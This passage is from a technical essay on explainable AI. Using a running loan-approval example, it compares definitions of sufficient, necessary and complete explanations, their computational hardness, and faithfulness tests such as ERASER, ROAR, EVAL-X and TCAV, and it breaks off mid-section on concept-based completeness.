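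A decision can have so many sufficient reasons that the full list is hard to use. Darwiche and Ji trained decision trees on public datasets and computed all sufficient reasons for up to 1,000 decisions per tree. The average decision had 2.8 on a dataset about adult incomes and about 1,833 on images of handwritten digits. The second average leaves out more than 600 of the 1,000 decisions, for which the program didn't finish within a minute. Someone who receives one of 1,833 reasons learns something true, but the search program determined which one they got. The complete reason is often much more compact than the list. Once the classifier has been converted into a suitable logical circuit, Darwiche and Hirth's algorithm computes the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons there are.

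### Sufficient with high probability

Guaranteeing a prediction against every possible input is a lot to ask, and for many models almost the whole input would be needed. A common relaxation requires only that the prediction survive with probability at least δ when someone draws the remaining features at random:

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

If all eight loan inputs are equally likely, fixing verified income alone preserves the approval of (1,1,1) with probability 3/4, because three of the four applicants with verified income have a guarantor or collateral. Fixing a guarantor alone preserves it with probability 1/2, as does fixing both a guarantor and collateral. If δ is 0.7, {x1} replaces both of the earlier two-feature reasons. It is shorter, and it tells the applicant the one feature she couldn't have been approved without.

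But the 3/4 depends partly on the other applicants. If only one in ten of them had a guarantor and one in ten had collateral, independently, then verified income would keep the approval with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, even though the lender's rule and the applicant were the same.

An early method of this kind is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a search for a rule that holds for the input and keeps the prediction with probability at least δ when the rest of the input changes at random. This probability is the rule's precision. Among the rules that reach the threshold, Anchors prefers the one with the highest coverage, the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. In the loan example, {x1} has a precision of 3/4 and a coverage of 1/2, while {x1, x2} has a precision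 of 1 and a coverage of 1/4.

Watson and colleagues compared Anchors with their own method, LENS, on 100 cases from a German credit dataset with a threshold of 0.9. Anchors missed the threshold in 14 per cent of cases and LENS in none. Anchors estimates precision from samples, and its default setting allows a failure rate of 10 per cent, so its result was not far above that limit. LENS did better because it examines every subset of features, which is possible only when there are few features.

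*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, by Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), belongs to the same family. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), describes the method as a greedy search for a small set of features that keeps the model's average output close to the original output. For an approval by a model that returns only 0 or 1, the average output equals the probability of keeping the decision. For a model that returns probabilities, the two can differ. If the output is 0.95 for half of the random completions and 0.45 for the other half, the average is 0.7, but with a decision threshold of 0.5, the decision changes for half of the completions.

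### Why are local reasons harder to find than global ones?

One way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all the features and remove them one at a time, as long as the remaining features are still sufficient. This works because adding features to a set with the absolute guarantee preserves the guarantee. So once no single feature can be removed, no group can be either, and the search can stop.

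Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects the earlier results and adds new ones. In the table, "polynomial" means that some algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any NP-hard problem. "Minimal" means that removing any feature or group of features would make the reason insufficient, which is a weaker condition than "smallest".

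| What to find | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one input | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest contrastive reason for one input | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Minimal δ-sufficient set for one input | NP-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely | NP-hard, even over a fixed dataset |
| Minimal δ-sufficient set for the whole model | Polynomial if features are independent | Polynomial over a fixed dataset |

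The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" For the smallest sufficient reason, the choice is a set of features and the responses are all the values of the others. Probabilistic versions involve a different question. In a simple model of it, Darwiche (2020, *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*) splits the inputs of a logical circuit into two groups and asks whether some setting of the first group makes the circuit return 1 for most settings of the second. This is the standard problem for the class NP^PP, which contains NP. Bassan and colleagues report a proof by Wäldchen and others that finding probabilistic sufficient reasons is at least this hard for classifiers written as an AND of OR-statements.

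These are worst-case results, and the computation can be faster in practice. Darwiche and Ji's algorithm for finding the shortest sufficient reasons usually took milliseconds on the trees and decision graphs they tested, and ran out of time on 37 of 13,963 decisions. They did not test neural networks in their original form.

The last two rows of the table are surprising because explaining a whole model sounds harder than explaining one decision. The reason for these results is that adding a feature to the fixed set can make the explanation less sufficient. For the applicant (1,1,0), fixing her verified income keeps her approved with probability 3/4. If we also fix her lack of collateral, the probability falls to 1/2, because the decision then depends only on the guarantor.

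Dropping features one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a model returns 1 only when two yes/no features agree, and each feature is independently "yes" for one input in ten. We want to explain the output 1 for an input with two yeses, and we count a set of features as sufficient if fixing their values gives that output with probability at least δ = 0.8. Fixing both features guarantees the output. If we drop either one, the probability falls to 0.1, so the search stops with two features. But dropping both gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the empty set is sufficient.

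A global δ-sufficient set has to reach the threshold on average over all inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when a set gains a feature. If the model approves a fraction p of the inputs that share certain values, two of those inputs drawn at random get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Learning one more feature divides the group into smaller ones. Some of these may be more mixed than the original group, but the average of p² + (1 − p)² can't fall, because the function is convex. Learning about collateral lowered the probability from 3/4 to 1/2 for the applicant without it, but raises it from 3/4 to 1 for approved applicants who have it. In the loan model, the average rises from 17/32 for no features to 13/16 for income, 7/8 for income and guarantor, and 1 for all three features.

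The search by dropping features therefore works again, provided one can calculate the average. Over a fixed dataset, this takes a manageable number of model runs. Bassan and colleagues also prove that, if the features are independent, a simple greedy method finds a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest global set. For contrastive sets, the factor grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has just one row.

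A globally sufficient set is easier to find partly because it guarantees less for each person. Verified income alone preserves the prediction with an average probability of 13/16, but it preserves the refusal of applicant (1,0,0) with a probability of only 1/4. An absolute global guarantee would fix this but would be almost useless as a summary. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that exactly one minimal set then exists and that it contains every feature that ever affects the output, which for the lender means all three features.

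### Logical, probabilistic and causal necessity

In logic, x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x. "If y then x" is equivalent to "if not x then not y", so either can define necessity. Watson and colleagues point out that the two are no longer equivalent once probabilities replace implications. For example, the share of approved applicants who have a guarantor can differ from the share of applicants without a guarantor whom the lender refuses.

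Causal versions come apart further. Pearl's probability of sufficiency considers cases that lack both the cause and the outcome, and gives the chance that introducing the cause would produce the outcome. His probability of necessity considers cases that have both, and gives the chance that removing the cause would remove the outcome. If changing one feature leaves the others alone, we can calculate all of these from the eight rows of the loan table:

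| Measure | Verified income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: share of applicants with the feature who get approval | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Necessity: share of approved applicants who have the feature | 1 | 2/3 |
| Necessity, inverse form: share of applicants without the feature who get a refusal | 1 | 3/4 |
| Pearl's sufficiency: share of refused applicants without the feature who would get approval with it | 3/4 | 1/3 |
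| Pearl's necessity: share of approved applicants with the feature who would get a refusal without it | 1 | 1/2 |

The measures agree on verified income, so testing them only on that feature would make the choice between them seem unimportant. For the guarantor, the three versions of necessity give 2/3, 3/4 and 1/2. Watson and colleagues prove that Pearl's necessity measures how sufficient the feature's absence is for the opposite outcome. Neither of Pearl's two measures corresponds to the share of approved applicants who have the feature.

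LENS collects the minimal sets whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, then reports the share of cases with the outcome that at least one of the sets covers. This share is the measure that bears on completeness. In the loan model, {x1, x2} covers two of the three approved applicants. Adding {x1, x3} raises the share to 1, so the sets together explain every approval. Watson and colleagues compare sufficiency to a classifier's precision and the share of cases covered to its recall. Anchors returns a single rule and has no counterpart to this share.

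Watson and colleagues also compared the sets found by LENS with the top-ranked features from SHAP, a Shapley-based attribution method, on 50 cases from the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam dataset. At every size from one to nine features, the best LENS set was more sufficient than the top SHAP features. This is expected, since LENS searches for sufficient sets, but it means that the features with the largest attributions need not be the most sufficient set of their size.

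Causal relations among the features can also change which parts of the input are sufficient. For example, an applicant who gets a better job will probably save more, though a lender's model may treat job and savings as separate inputs. In another experiment on the credit data, Watson and colleagues let a change in one feature spread to the features that depend on it. Changing features early in the causal chain was then sufficient to reverse decisions that would have required other changes if the features were treated as independent.

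### Measuring both with counterfactuals

A counterfactual example is an altered copy of the input for which the model gives a different output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses such examples to measure both properties. It illustrates its definitions with a model that returns 1 when 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 is at least 0.5. With yes/no features, this model is equivalent to the lender's rule.

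Their measure of sufficiency, β, is the probability that the output stays the same when a set of features keeps its values and the rest vary. Their measure of necessity, α, is the probability that the set is a cause of the output, given that the set has its values and the output has occurred. α therefore depends on what counts as a cause. A but-for cause is one whose removal would by itself change the output. The guarantor's α is then 1/2, because the guarantor decides the approval of (1,1,0) but makes no difference to (1,1,1). An actual cause, in Halpern's sense, only has to make a difference under some setting of the other features. The guarantor would decide the approval of (1,1,1) if that applicant had no collateral, so its α rises to 1. When either of two features would have been enough for the output, actual causation counts both as causes, while but-for causation counts neither.

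Calculating α and β exactly would take too long for most models, so Mothilal and colleagues had programs search for counterfactuals under restrictions. They tested whether a feature was necessary by allowing only that feature to change, and whether it was sufficient by holding it fixed and allowing everything else to change. They tested the features ranked highest by SHAP and by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input. These features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of three income and credit datasets, the programs found more counterfactuals by changing the features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three.

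That comparison favours the larger group, since a program that can change more features has more ways to find a counterfactual. A failed search also doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. Comparisons between single features give stronger evidence. On hospital data with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than changing its first. The methods also ranked different features first when explaining the model's predictions of hospital admission. LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and the counterfactual method DiCE ranked the triage measurements highest.

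### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

Bharti, Yi and Sulam define sufficiency and necessity for models with any numerical output. Their definitions use f_S(x), the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest come from a reference distribution. With no features fixed, this is the baseline average f_∅. A set S is ε-sufficient if f_S(x) is within ε of the model's output f(x). It is ε-necessary if the average output with only the features outside S fixed is within ε of f_∅.

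This is an unusual meaning of "necessary". The whole input always satisfies it, and adding a useless feature to a necessary set leaves it necessary. A set meets this definition if nothing that matters remains outside it, which is closer to what other authors mean by completeness. The logical definition can classify the same set the opposite way. In the loan example, a guarantor and collateral together form a logically necessary reason for the approval of (1,1,1), because the loan is refused if both are removed. But they are not necessary in the first sense, because verified income alone still gives an average output of 3/4, far above the baseline of 3/8.

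To get both properties, Bharti, Yi and Sulam minimise a weighted average of the two gaps, subject to a limit on the size of S:

w × |f(x) − f_S(x)| + (1 − w) × |f_R(x) − f_∅|

R again stands for the features outside S, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. These are the values for the approval of (1,1,1), with all inputs equally likely:

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined, w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
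| Income | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Guarantor | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/16 |
| Income and guarantor | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Guarantor and collateral | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the combined gap is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/w and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − w), because neither gap can be negative. So a small combined gap means that both gaps are small, unless w is close to 0 or 1.

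Bharti, Yi and Sulam also show when a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap. They call a set super-sufficient if it stays ε-sufficient no matter which features are added to it. Suppose a super-sufficient set and a necessary set had no feature in common. The features outside the necessary set would include the super-sufficient set, so fixing them would bring the average output within ε of f(x). By the definition of necessity, the same average would also be within ε of the baseline. These can't both be true if f(x) and the baseline are more than 2ε apart, so the sets must share a feature.

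If one set is super-sufficient and another is super-necessary, their union has both properties. If one set contains the other, the larger set therefore has both. In the loan example with ε = 1/8, income alone is necessary and income and guarantor together are sufficient, so the pair is both. The "super" condition matters because adding a fact can make a set less sufficient, as adding the fact about collateral did to verified income for the applicant (1,1,0).

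The experiments start with two tables of ten features each, one synthetic and one from a survey of incomes in California. For 100 new cases per table, Bharti, Yi and Sulam found the best sets of at most three, six and nine features as they shifted the weight w from necessity to sufficiency. The chosen features changed considerably, but how quickly they changed depended on the size limit. For the synthetic data with nine features allowed, the large changes came only when w exceeded 0.8.

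They also tested a network that recognises smiles in photographs of celebrities with about 94 per cent accuracy. The mouth alone was sufficient for the prediction, but it wasn't necessary, because when they removed it and had a generative model fill it in, the new faces still smiled. The necessary region also included the dimples and eyes. When they removed that larger region and filled it in, half of the new faces had no smile.

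Another experiment used a network that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. On 20 scans that the network had classified as positive, the sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, whereas the necessary regions included at least part of every one. Four standard attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, often produced sufficient regions at low cut-offs but never necessary ones. The sample was small, and the searches were approximate, so the regions may not be the smallest possible. Still, the pattern is consistent with the loan example, since one haemorrhage is enough for a positive result and a sufficient explanation can therefore leave out the others.

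In one scan, masking the necessary region lowered the network's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for an average image. By Bharti, Yi and Sulam's definition, nothing informative remained. But if the network reports a haemorrhage whenever its output exceeds 0.5, it would have reported one even with the region masked, so by the but-for standard the region made no difference.

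## Can sufficiency be measured by keeping some inputs and deleting the rest?

For a film review several hundred words long, it is impractical to test a sufficient reason against every possible replacement for the other words, or even a random sample of them. The preservation check takes less computation, because the tester keeps the words in the rationale, deletes the rest and runs the model once.

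DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this test into two scores. ERASER is a benchmark, a shared set of data and measures on which researchers compare methods. Its seven text datasets include film reviews, factual claims and reports of medical trials, and people have marked the passages in them that support the right answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, let r be the rationale, and let x∖r be the text without it. The scores are

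sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score means that the rationale is more sufficient. A high comprehensiveness score means that the model loses confidence when the rationale is deleted. Either score can be negative, because deleting words sometimes makes a model more confident.

Deleting a rationale leaves only the words outside it, so the rationale's comprehensiveness is the sufficiency score of those words. DeYoung and colleagues intend comprehensiveness to measure whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, but a high score only shows that the remaining words can't support the prediction by themselves.

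Many methods rank words instead of selecting them. For these, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. On film reviews, LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random rankings. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, matched the human-marked passages better than LIME did, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.13. A rationale can therefore look right to people without having much effect on the model. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that their scores are the best measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model behaves or computes.

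### The replacement rule in the loan example

The loan model can't run on an application with blanks, so the tester has to decide what "deleted" means. One choice is to set deleted features to 0. Another is to average the outputs over random values, as Bharti, Yi and Sulam do. These are the scores for the approval of (1,1,1):

| Rationale | Sufficiency, deleted = 0 | Comprehensiveness, deleted = 0 | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, random |
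|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {x2} | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {x1, x2} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {x2, x3} | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5/8 |

For the same model, applicant and rationale, the sufficiency score depends on what replaces the deleted features. If they become 0, verified income gets the worst possible score, because the lender refuses (1,0,0). If they vary at random, income alone preserves the approval with probability 3/4, so its score under the second rule is 1/4. If the tester takes their values from another approved applicant, (1,1,0), the score is 0.

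Income also gets a perfect comprehensiveness score when deleting a feature means setting it to 0, even though a guarantor or collateral was needed too. So a perfect score doesn't mean the rationale is complete.

The results are stranger for refusals, where the score is the probability of refusal. The applicant (0,1,1) has a guarantor and collateral but no verified income. If the rationale is her guarantor, the tester keeps that feature and sets the rest to 0. The lender still refuses, so the guarantor gets a perfect sufficiency score. An empty rationale would get the same score. Her unverified income, the only sufficient reason for the refusal, gets a comprehensiveness score of 0, because it was already 0 and deleting it changes nothing. Every feature in this model counts in the applicant's favour, so setting features to 0 is the harshest possible test of a reason for approval and the most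 lenient test of a reason for refusal.

### Are deleted inputs too unlike the training data?

The input (1,0,0) describes an ordinary applicant, but a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is unlike the images a classifier is normally trained on. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a drop in accuracy on such images is ambiguous, because the deleted pixels may have mattered or the classifier may just fail on strange images.

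"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposes a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels in every training and test image, and the tester replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour. The tester then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measures their accuracy on the altered test images. If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should drop sharply.

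Retraining can greatly improve a model's accuracy on inputs with deletions. A ResNet classifier had an accuracy of 76.68 per cent on clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After random deletion of 90 per cent of the pixels, the original network's accuracy was 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop in the original network's accuracy therefore occurred because it had not been trained on such images, not because information was missing.

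The same result makes sufficiency hard to test on photographs. If a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy, almost any selection will look fairly sufficient. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, the accuracies for different methods were so close that the test barely distinguished good rankings from bad ones. Deleting the top-ranked pixels distinguished the methods better. In that test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did worse than random rankings on all three image datasets, while two methods that combine many noisy gradients did much better.

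But the explanation is about the original network, not the retrained one. In the lending example, the payslip entry always matches verified income, and the lender's model ignores it. Deleting income and retraining would produce a model that uses the payslip and makes the same decisions. ROAR would show no loss, although the original model can't approve anyone without verified income. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide a loss until all of them are gone, so they delete pixels at several levels. They also advise testers to mask, before retraining, any inputs that the original model is known to ignore. That would solve the payslip case, but nobody may know which inputs a large network ignores.

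A method can also rank higher on a retraining test without revealing anything more about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the changes couldn't have added information about how the model decides. The altered maps still often got better ROAR scores. Blurrier maps tended to score better across three image datasets, and a variant of the test called ROAD showed the same pattern.

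### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the claim that the drop in confidence is ambiguous. They argue that if a fixed model's confidence falls after someone replaces features in its input, the replacement caused the fall. A model that was familiar with the altered input might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

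Hase and colleagues' own objection is that an explanation can be "socially misaligned", meaning that it conveys something other than what people think it conveys. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the tester deletes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The classifier never saw that symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its initial random settings and its designers' choices. The sufficiency score compares the original output with this arbitrary one.

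They compared five ways of deleting words on two datasets, using ten versions each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They deleted the same random words each time and measured how often the model still answered correctly. Masking the words or blocking the model's attention to them reduced accuracy least. Replacing them with zeros was up to 10 points worse, and averaging over plausible replacement words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse. Replacement words can also add misleading evidence, so this last result doesn't prove that they are unfamiliar to the model.

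Their remedy is to show the model incomplete inputs during training. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but with 50 to 95 per cent of its words deleted at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but improved accuracy on incomplete texts by as much as 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the deletion rules they retrained with.

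The sufficiency scores changed too. These are the scores, in percentage points, on a dataset where the model decides how two sentences are logically related:

| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors does better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the other. Random search tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. On the ordinary model, it found selections that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs. Random search also had better sufficiency scores than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, so a good score may come more from the search than from insight into the model.

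Suppose the loan model were trained this way, accepting "unknown" as a value and learning from applications with random entries marked unknown. Given only a verified income, its best prediction would be a 3/4 probability of approval. The sufficiency score of {x1} would then be 1/4, the same as under random replacement, because the model would in effect have learned to average over the missing values.

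I think this is the best reply to the out-of-distribution objection for a developer who can choose how to train a model. It's less useful to an auditor who has to explain a model that is already making decisions. Retraining would change that model, so the auditor would again be explaining a different one.

### Can the choice of features give away the answer?

Some methods train two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the rationales from such systems as faithful by construction, because the predictor receives no other input, so they don't compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them.

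In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this reasoning. They trained one such system, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and allowed the selector to show the predictor only one pixel of each image. The predictor still identified the digit with 96 per cent accuracy. One pixel can't contain that much evidence about a digit, but its position can work as a code. The selector recognises the digit and picks a pixel whose position stands for, say, "seven", and the predictor learns what each position means.

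The loan model has two possible outputs and three features, so the selector can encode the output in its choice of feature. It could show the guarantor entry for every approval and the collateral entry for every refusal. The predictor would then always be right, whatever the entries contained, and the sufficiency score would be perfect. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a system penalized for each selected feature shows at most one, so training rewards this kind of code.

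A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death in patients with chest pain. The selector can show the scan or the X-ray depending on the blood result, and the predictor can infer that result from which one it receives. The explanations then never include the blood test, although it matters for every patient.

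ROAR can't reliably catch this, because a retrained network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability 1/2, regardless of the input. The choice of visible features then carries no information, so the evaluator has to learn from their values. An ideal evaluator shown only that an applicant has a guarantor gives approval a probability of 1/2, so the code no longer helps. Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator is again a different model, so its scores may not reflect what the original model relies on.

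EVAL-X can also miss subtler codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that builds rationales for film reviews by selecting words according to how strongly they are associated with the model's predicted label. The only information it uses from the model is that label. With only ten words per review, the evaluator recovered the label with 83.7 per cent accuracy, and EVAL-X didn't flag the rationales as encoded. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "dull", and the model's predicted label is negative, the method shows only "dull". EVAL-X doesn't flag this because "dull" is evidence of a negative label, even though the method used the label to choose it.

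*Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers such cases. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even when their values are already known. The paper also shows that existing scores, including EVAL-X, don't reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones.

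### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Another approach is to build a dataset in which deletion leaves a natural-looking input. *FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, consists of computer-generated images of invented bird species, which differ in their beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The software can draw a bird without a beak instead of covering the beak with a grey patch. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so deleting a part doesn't produce an input unlike those the model was trained on.

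To test completeness, the tester can keep only the parts that an explanation marks as important, or remove only those parts, and see whether the predicted species changes. Because the species are invented, the tester also knows which combinations of parts are enough to identify each one, and can compare the explanation with them. Another test checks whether the explanation marks things that don't affect the output as important, so a method can't pass by marking everything.

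This deals with the grey patches, but the tester still has to choose between keeping and removing. A species may also be identifiable from its beak alone or its tail alone, in which case removing the beak changes nothing. This is the same problem as in the example of the guarantor and the collateral, and better images can't resolve it. The results also may not carry over to photographs, where objects rarely have five separable parts.

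### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask what these tests have in common. They describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what model response to count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e of input x is

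Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ∼ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison, and A combines the assessments, usually by averaging. ERASER's sufficiency uses one comparison, the input with only the rationale left, and a high score on it is favourable. Its comprehensiveness also uses one comparison, the input without the rationale, and a low score is favourable.

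Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. One is infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed for attributions. It is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how various alterations of the input change the output. For the approval of (1,1,1), resetting one feature at a time to 0 lowers the output by 1, 0 and 0. The attributions (1, 0, 0) have an infidelity of 0, and the Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) have an infidelity of 1/18. If the only alteration resets all three features together, infidelity is the square of the completeness error, which is 0 for both sets of attributions.

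Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations differently. Their example has four yes/no features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zeros. The model's score is 20 for the full input, and resetting each feature on its own lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these four changes, while the other two measures treat the two features with the largest attributions as the rationale.

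| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The first list predicts the four single changes perfectly, but features 1 and 2 by themselves give a score of only 1. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are present, but very little when only feature 2 is. The third list scores highest on comprehensiveness because deleting features 3 and 4 leaves only this weak pair. The model behaves reasonably, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score. The proof shows that the three measures aren't interchangeable, but not how often such reversals happen in trained models.

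Shanklin and colleagues argue that both can measure faithfulness, because faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features doesn't specify the claim. "Income and guarantor" could mean that the approval depended on these two facts or that they were enough for it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for, which they illustrate with notices of credit refusal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise holds that no single measure is enough for every task.

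The argument is convincing about sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which do test different claims, but less so as an account of faithfulness in general. The three-part form admits only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test of the model's internal computation. The eight measures therefore share a standard of accuracy partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them, and the researchers limit their conclusion to measures of this kind.

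Knowing the purpose may not settle the replacement rule either. A lender that wants its explanations to list facts that were enough for approval still has to decide whether deleting the guarantor input means the applicant has no guarantor or might have one. The set {x1} scores 1 on the first reading and 1/4 on the second. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such a choice is part of what faithfulness means in a given setting or only a matter of how to measure it.

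## How is the completeness of a set of concepts measured?

A tester cannot delete a concept such as stripes from an input as easily as words or pixels. Researchers who explain image classifiers through concepts therefore work mostly inside the network, where they look for a direction in the activations that stands for the concept.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a widely used method of this kind. To test the concept "striped", the user collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to tell the two groups apart by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV calculates whether a tiny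 step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. Even a random set of pictures yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV only helps a user who already suspects that a particular concept, such as stripes, matters. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that automates the search for concepts. ACE cuts images of one class into segments of three sizes, groups segments with similar activations, discards outliers and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each concept to be meaningful to people, coherent and important for the class. When they showed people six image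 segments and asked which one didn't belong, the answers were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for concepts that humans had labelled.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that, with both methods, each concept on a list may matter to the prediction while the whole list is still not enough to make it. The loan model has this problem if we treat its features as concepts and use the polynomial x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3) to get slopes. The slope in verified income is positive for all three approved applicants, so income has a TCAV score of 1. The slope in the guarantor is positive only for the approved applicant without collateral, so the guarantor has a score of 1/3. Both concepts matter, but someone who knows only these two can't tell whether an applicant with verified income and no guarantor gets the loan.

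Ghorbani and colleagues tested sufficiency after ACE had ranked the concepts. In 1,000 test images from 100 classes, the top five concepts were enough to reach about 80 per cent of the network's original accuracy. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image, and for 20 of the classes the network classified more than 80 per cent of the resulting images correctly. For example, it classified scattered basketball jerseys as "basketball". ACE's concepts can therefore be jointly sufficient, but ACE ranks them one at a time and doesn't select them for joint sufficiency.

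### From activations to a completeness score

The completeness score that other researchers now use comes from the revised version of a preprint by Yeh and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2020. Its definition splits the network f at one layer into two functions. Φ turns an input x into the activations at that layer, and h turns those activations into the output, so that f(x) = h(Φ(x)). An input can have several parts, such as patches of an image or short runs of words, and each part has its own activation vector.

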